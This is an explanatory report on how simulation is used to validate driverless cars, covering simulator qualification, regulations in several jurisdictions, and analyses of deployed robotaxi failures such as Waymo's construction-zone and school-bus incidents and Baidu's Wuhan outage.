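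3. **Consider what happens if the simulator is wrong.** An error in how the taxi parks might cause a scrape, but an error in how it detects pedestrians could kill someone. The simulation of pedestrians therefore needs stronger evidence.

4. **Estimate numerical errors.** Suppose the program updates the taxi's position every 0.1 seconds, using its speed at the start of each step. When the taxi brakes from 50 km/h, this adds about 0.7 meters to its stopping distance. Steps of 0.01 seconds reduce the error to 0.07 meters.

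5. **Compare the simulator with physical tests and explain the differences.** On the track, the real taxi stops 0.6 meters later than the simulated one. The engineers trace this to a delay in the brakes, correct the model and check it on new runs.

6. **Justify any use beyond the tested conditions.** If the track runs covered 30 to 50 km/h, the engineers need a reason to trust the simulator at 20. Earlier UN guidelines recommend this step, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out.

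7. **Link the results to the safety case.** An assessor should be able to start from the claim about pedestrians and find the runs, the software version and the validation tests behind it.

Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a smaller difference between simulation and reality helps only if engineers have established how that difference affects the claim. An accurate simulator can't make up for badly chosen scenarios or a wrong definition of a pass.

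### What the assessor checks

The assessor reviews the simulated, track and road evidence together. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring the "combined coverage" of all three to be sufficient to support the safety case. Neither high mileage nor a large number of simulations is enough on its own. The paragraph includes real-world testing, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates the rules when it claims that "miles driven is not evidence".

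A manufacturer must also explain how it selected its scenarios and must set its own metrics and targets for covering the ODD. The scenarios must include ordinary driving, dangerous situations and faults such as a failed sensor. According to the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), manufacturers should consider four things: the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. None of these alone can document coverage robustly, according to the same guidance.

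Assessors can also run confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed clarifying that these tests may be virtual, provided they stay within what the toolchain can do. Virtual tests would let an assessor try many more scenarios than the manufacturer chose. But if they run in the manufacturer's simulator, they will repeat any errors in it, so the assessor also needs some physical tests.

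### Questions the UN rules leave open

Negotiators couldn't agree on detailed guidance for judging how serious a simulator's errors would be. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they considered several options, then dropped the passage, leaving assessors with older guidelines. It also reports that they edited the proposed guidance on scenarios to remove references to statistical methods for choosing the number of tests. A manufacturer has to justify its number, but one might settle on 500 runs and another on 50,000 for similar claims.

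The main guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could enter into force. In September 2026 the UK listed inconsistencies in the regulation, including requirements with no matching instructions for assessors. These gaps matter more because countries will recognize one another's approvals, so a car that one authority approves on weak simulation evidence can reach roads in countries whose authorities would have rejected that evidence. Workshops that began in October are meant to make countries apply the rules more uniformly.

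End-to-end systems also make it harder for engineers to show that they have fixed the cause of a mistake, because they may be unable to trace it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that negotiators broadly agree that Regulation 185 applies to these systems without treating them as a special case, but are still discussing how well a manufacturer must be able to explain a failure. It also reports that they expect at least two rounds of amendments in the next phase of work.

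### A standard for qualifying simulators

A new standard, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for assessing simulators. It is the first international scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments used for automated vehicles, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish faster than a full standard. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work.

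The scheme qualifies a simulator at three levels. The examples here are illustrative:

| Level | What an assessor might check for the taxi |
|---|---|
| Performance | Does the simulated taxi detect a dummy and stop at nearly the same points as the real one? |
| Development process | Did the developers test each new version of the simulator and keep a record of its faults? |
| Usage | Did trained staff use the right version, and only for conditions in which it is valid? |

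All three are necessary because a simulator that matched track tests last year may have changed since, and an accurate simulator can still give misleading results when someone uses it to simulate fog. Manufacturers can include the qualification in their evidence for Regulation 185, but they still have to meet the regulation's own requirements. Qualifying the simulator doesn't establish that the car is safe or that the scenarios are complete.

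Combining models creates another difficulty because their errors can add up. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), which predates the ISO scheme, examines five earlier frameworks and concludes that all were designed for single models. Suppose a simulator's perception and brake models each react 0.1 seconds too early, and its tire model overstates braking force by 5%. Each error may look acceptable, but together they make the simulated taxi stop about 3.7 meters too soon from 50 km/h on the wet road. Engineers therefore have to test the complete simulator as well as its parts.

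Generative world models fit less easily into such a scheme, because a developer has no recording to compare with a flood that the model generated. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which contributed to the standard, told Highways News that the company looks forward to the standard covering "the latest advances in simulation methods". Wayve has developed generative simulators for testing its driving software, so it would benefit from a recognized way to qualify them. Until one exists, a developer that relies on generated scenes has to show for itself that they are accurate.

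### What governments require now

| Place | Approval before driverless cars carry the public | What simulation can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | An authority approves the vehicle type, and local authorities permit the service | Supply evidence if the toolchain is credible, but not replace all physical tests |
| United States, federal | None for driving ability; the maker certifies that the vehicle meets safety standards | Support the company's own decision |
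| California | Separate state permits for testing, deployment and passenger service | Support an application, but not replace staged road testing |
| United Kingdom | Permits for pilot services; a full authorization system is due in 2027 | Supply part of the safety evidence |
| China | Local permission for driverless taxis; national approval for Level 3 models | Supply evidence alongside track and road tests |

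**The European Union** already regulates fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426, which requires manufacturers to document their safety management, show that the car handles the relevant traffic scenarios and report data from cars in use. Authorities judge simulated results by the toolchain's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes these rules as a useful baseline but too general and qualitative to be scientifically rigorous. Authorities also carry out their own tests, and JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides guidance on them.

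The 2022 regulation also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of driving, although manufacturers may use another measure. Demonstrating that by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 41 years for a hundred cars driving 20 hours a day, so an applicant has to rely mostly on other evidence. When the EU adopted the regulation, it covered only small production runs, which for cars meant up to 1,500 of a type per year. The EU can incorporate UN regulations into its approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules (European Commission, 2025), so it can do this with Regulation 185.

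**The US federal government** doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags but include no test of whether software can drive. A company whose car meets the standards therefore needs no federal approval of its simulations or its safety case. A company with an unusual design, such as Zoox, may need an exemption from the standards. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of them apply to new designs, including vehicles with automated driving systems.

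The federal regulator acts mainly after deployment, by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and seeking recalls. In July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance. The update may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and the comment period is due to close in July 2027. Companies would be free to ignore the finished guidance unless the regulator also wrote binding rules.

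**California** requires more than federal law does. A company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy its cars, and a separate permit from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. Regulators can also restrict a service later, as when they barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

In April 2025, the DMV proposed rules that would require a safety case and, for cars, at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. Driving that far without an injury crash would show only that a car has fewer than about 60 injury crashes per million miles, roughly 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. That much testing can reveal frequent faults, but evidence about rarer ones has to come from the safety case.

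**The United Kingdom** passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Before authorizing a self-driving car, the government must be satisfied that the car can drive safely and legally without human supervision, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, and announced in 2025 that it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. The Act doesn't fix what share of testing companies may do in simulation.

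**China** combines national rules with local permits. Trial rules from 2021 require a car to complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 km of road testing in an area before it can carry people there on a trial basis. A thousand kilometers without a dangerous event shows only that such events are rarer than about one per 333 km, so this too is a basic check. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a more detailed method, proposed by Chinese researchers, for testing whether cars obey traffic rules. The method has 398 criteria and combines simulation, closed sites and real roads. China's representative told the UN forum in January 2026 that its own regulation would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

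Simulation may eventually replace some physical tests. EU law already allows computer models in the approval of some vehicle parts. The UK and the European Commission have proposed letting manufacturers choose virtual tests instead of physical ones under other UN vehicle rules, using Regulation 185 as a template. GlobalAutoRegs reports that negotiators still have to settle what qualifications authorities need to judge the simulations, how to define levels of credibility, and how large a safety margin to require when a simulated result is uncertain.

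## What have driverless cars got wrong since they were deployed?

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo issued three recalls of software that was already driving passengers with nobody at the wheel. Some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses, one had entered a flooded road, and others had driven into freeway construction zones. In such a recall, the company notifies the federal safety regulator and fixes the problem itself, usually with a software update.

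Simulated testing can miss a fault for several reasons. Engineers may have left the situation out, or the simulator may have got something important wrong, such as how a sign looks at night. The simulation may be accurate, but the engineers may have given the car the wrong rule. Each car may also behave sensibly by itself but cause problems when hundreds act at once, or when it has to deal with police, road crews or the company's own staff. Companies seldom publish the simulations they ran before a failure, so the causes they report to regulators are usually the best available evidence.

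### Freeway construction zones

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more such events happened on April 19, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An internal safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

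On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 driving systems, all in cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

Waymo says its cars drove into freeway construction zones because they sometimes failed to recognize the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It doesn't describe those hazards, but suppose a truck has stopped in the open lane and the lane behind the cones is empty. The cones stand several meters apart, so the car can pass between them without hitting any. If the planner mainly weighs the risk of collision, it will choose the closed lane, although people may be working around the next bend.

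A simulated test can contain the same mistake. If a run counts as a pass whenever the car hits nothing, a car that swerves into the empty closed lane will pass. Engineers need to penalize entering the lane, or put workers and equipment in it.

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, prioritized those zones over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that has entered one. Waymo told the regulator that freeway operations began to resume on June 25, but according to Sataua, freeway rides gradually returned in late July. Both dates could be right if the cars drove without paying passengers at first.

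The fix did not work, and on November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car seemed to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesman blamed "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment, which had continued after the corrective actions in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

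Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It does not appear to have resumed them by early December. The DMV will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

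Waymo has not publicly explained the November incursions. The June update may have failed to fix the original faults, or the cars may have encountered a kind of closure it didn't cover. Crews lay out each construction zone a little differently and may change it overnight, so a car that handles simulated copies of the April and May closures could still fail at the next one. Waymo also has not said publicly whether it simulated such closures before April or how it tested the update.

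### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for one and then drove on while the arm was still out.

The cause was a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had a feature to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off to clear the road.

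The feature had caused no such trouble before, so testing the new prediction software alone might not have revealed the problem. Engineers would have had to test the whole system with stopped school buses. Log replay would suit this test well because the car should stay stopped and so never has to leave its recorded path.

But the test would also need to check for traffic violations as well as collisions. Waymo knows of no collisions caused by this fault. Its published collision-avoidance tests count collisions and serious injuries, so they wouldn't count it as a failure if a car crept past a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo may well have separate tests for traffic law, but the recall report doesn't describe any.

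Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analyzing a rise in such events. The company installed a correction between November 5 and 17, after what it calls "successful validation", and recalled 3,067 driving systems in December.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation in October because of a media report. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to describe every test and simulation related to the problem. The answer would help establish whether Waymo had looked for the problem before the August release. NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to convert the 19 violations that Austin's school district documented into a failure rate.

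The violations continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, according to a preliminary account by federal accident investigators (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

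With better perception software, the car might not have needed help. But it stopped correctly and requested help in time, and the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. A simulation in which remote assistants are always right will record this encounter as a success.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

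### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads. The car had detected the water but responded wrongly, so more realistic images of water would have been of little use in this case.

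Waymo doesn't explain why the car kept going. A car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, and a simulator that ignores the water's depth could make driving on look like the better choice. In that simulator, a car that slows down and drives through the water will come out undamaged.

Waymo had published a generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac two months earlier, but a car can stop in a cul-de-sac without much danger. The company has not said whether it had simulated floods on faster roads before the incident.

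On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but did not make the cars better at handling floods, and it depends on Waymo predicting where the water will be. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the recall report in May. It is not publicly known whether the cars now stop for floodwater.

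### The Cruise collision

The worst failure of a driverless taxi in California happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

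Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible, but it was disastrous here because the car had failed to detect that the woman was underneath it. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after such a collision.

Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar event with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the roughly 5 million miles its cars had driven without a driver gave them a 5% to 39% chance of meeting at least one such event. Road testing could therefore easily have missed it. Simulation could have included it, but only if engineers had thought of a person trapped under the car and modeled what the sensors would detect. Cruise did not publish whether it had simulated this.

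California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, so the new software never had a proper trial in driverless service.

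### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes they first requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go.

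This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to come in much faster than usual, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo told the state's utilities commission that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. City officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxi during December power outage*.

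A small increase in requests can cause a long queue. Suppose 70 assistants each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 130 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 150 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait more than four minutes. A simulation of one car at one dark signal would not reproduce this queue, however realistic it was.

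Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, pointed out that some of the cars were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent.

Emergency crews dealing with the cars' mistakes once waited 53 minutes on hold before reaching anyone at Waymo, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, told the utilities commission about three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

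Koopman, the safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, although the cars were designed to request confirmation. Waymo says it introduced these requests early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The company had therefore prepared its cars for dark traffic signals, but had not adjusted the procedure for a much larger fleet.

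Waymo promised to improve its emergency procedures and to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross intersections where the traffic lights are out more decisively. No one yet knows whether these changes will work in another large outage. They could also create a new danger if the cars now cross some intersections where a remote assistant would have told them to wait.

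Waymo has not published any earlier simulation of a city-wide power cut. It also withheld the number of stalled cars at first, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). California has since allowed local emergency officials to order driverless cars out of an area, the Sierra Daily News reports.

### Baidu's stalled cars in Wuhan

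Baidu's Apollo Go service had a similar failure on the evening of March 31, 2026, but without a power cut. At least 100 of its cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, according to a traffic police officer in a video cited by Reuters (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that some passengers were stranded for hours and that videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

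The police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) adds that the suspected failure triggered safety stops and left some cars on an expressway. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the cars were running again the next morning, while the exact cause was still under investigation. Baidu restarted the service before anyone had publicly explained the failure, so outsiders cannot tell what it fixed or whether the failure could happen again.

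Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car with a fault, but if a shared fault stops a hundred cars, they can block traffic across a city. Engineers can test for this in simulation by cutting off a shared service, such as a data link, for every car in a fleet and checking where the cars stop. Baidu has not published such a test.

### What a more realistic simulator would fix

Waymo joins its two causes of the construction-zone incidents with "and/or", so it isn't clear how many incursions each of them explains. The other cases are easier to sort, although the sorting relies on what companies and investigators have disclosed:

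| Failure | Likely gap | Would more realism help? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars miss ramp-closure signs | The scene may have been simulated wrongly or left out | Yes, if the simulated signs were too easy to recognize |
| Waymo cars drive between cones | Wrong rule | Only if the test also penalizes entering the closed lane |
| Waymo cars move off beside a school bus | Wrong rule, exposed by a software change | No, recorded encounters would do |
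| An assistant misidentifies a school bus | Dealings between cars and people | No, the test has to include human mistakes |
| A Waymo car slows for a flood but enters it | Wrong rule | Partly, if the water's depth affects the simulated car |
| A Cruise car drags a pedestrian | The situation may have been left out | Partly, if engineers include a person under the car |
| A Waymo car tries to pass a traffic break | Dealings with police, perhaps a wrong rule | Only if the simulated police behave like real ones |
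| Waymo cars stall in a power cut | Fleet and staff | No, the test has to include many cars and their assistants |
| Baidu cars stop across Wuhan | Fleet | No, the test has to include a shared fault |

Better simulated images would help most directly with the missed signs. Suppose a simulator always shows closure signs clean, upright and well lit, while on real ramps some are dirty or half hidden by a truck. The car could recognize every simulated sign and still drive past a real one. Engineers can check for this error by comparing how often the software detects signs in simulated images and in recordings of the same ramps.

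Simulating the flood and the Cruise collision realistically requires modelling how water and physical contact affect the car and its sensors. These effects are harder to model than the appearance of a street, and few recordings of them exist.

For most of the other failures, engineers need to change what they test or how they score it. Even a perfect copy of an Austin street would not reveal the school-bus fault if the test scored the car only on avoiding collisions. A simulation of the power cut could represent the cars as dots on a map, provided it included realistic numbers of requests, assistants and phone calls. It would need much less computing power than one with camera images, though engineers would have to guess how many cars would request help at once.

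### Were these failures few and mostly harmless?

A defender of driverless cars could reply that these events are a tiny share of the more than half a million rides Waymo provides each week. None of the construction-zone or school-bus incidents is known to have injured anyone. By Waymo's count, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five apparently did in Austin in January. Waymo can correct a fault in every car within weeks of finding it.

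Waymo began installing its school-bus correction 44 days after the first known incident and restricting its cars on flood-prone roads on the day of the flood. No regulator could change the habits of human drivers that quickly. The failures described here are no reason to doubt that Waymo's cars have prevented many injuries overall.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence that these mistakes carry little risk. Waymo and the DMV have described 16 construction-zone incursions: six in April, seven in May and three in November. If none of them caused a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit for the risk of a collision is still about 17% per incursion. The real risk may be much lower, but 16 incursions are too few to show that.

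Crash statistics also leave out some harm, such as when a stalled car delays a fire engine and someone at the fire is worse off as a result. In January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). That collision may have been unavoidable, but it shows why driving past a school bus is dangerous even when a car's sensors are working.

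The least convincing part of the defense is the claim that Waymo learns quickly from its failures. Most of the school-bus violations under review happened after the fix, and the November incursions happened more than four months after every driverless car had received the construction-zone update. Waymo can add each failure to its tests within days, but a test built from one closure or one school bus mainly shows that the car can handle that case. To find out whether the car has learned the general rule, engineers have to vary the layout, the light, the traffic and the remote assistant's answer, and test the fix on some variations they did not use to develop it.

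Waymo could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many stopped school buses and freeway closures its cars encounter, and how often they respond wrongly, before and after each update. Ten school bus violations would support the view that the problem is small if the cars had encountered a million stopped buses, but if they had encountered only a thousand, they would be failing at one in every hundred.
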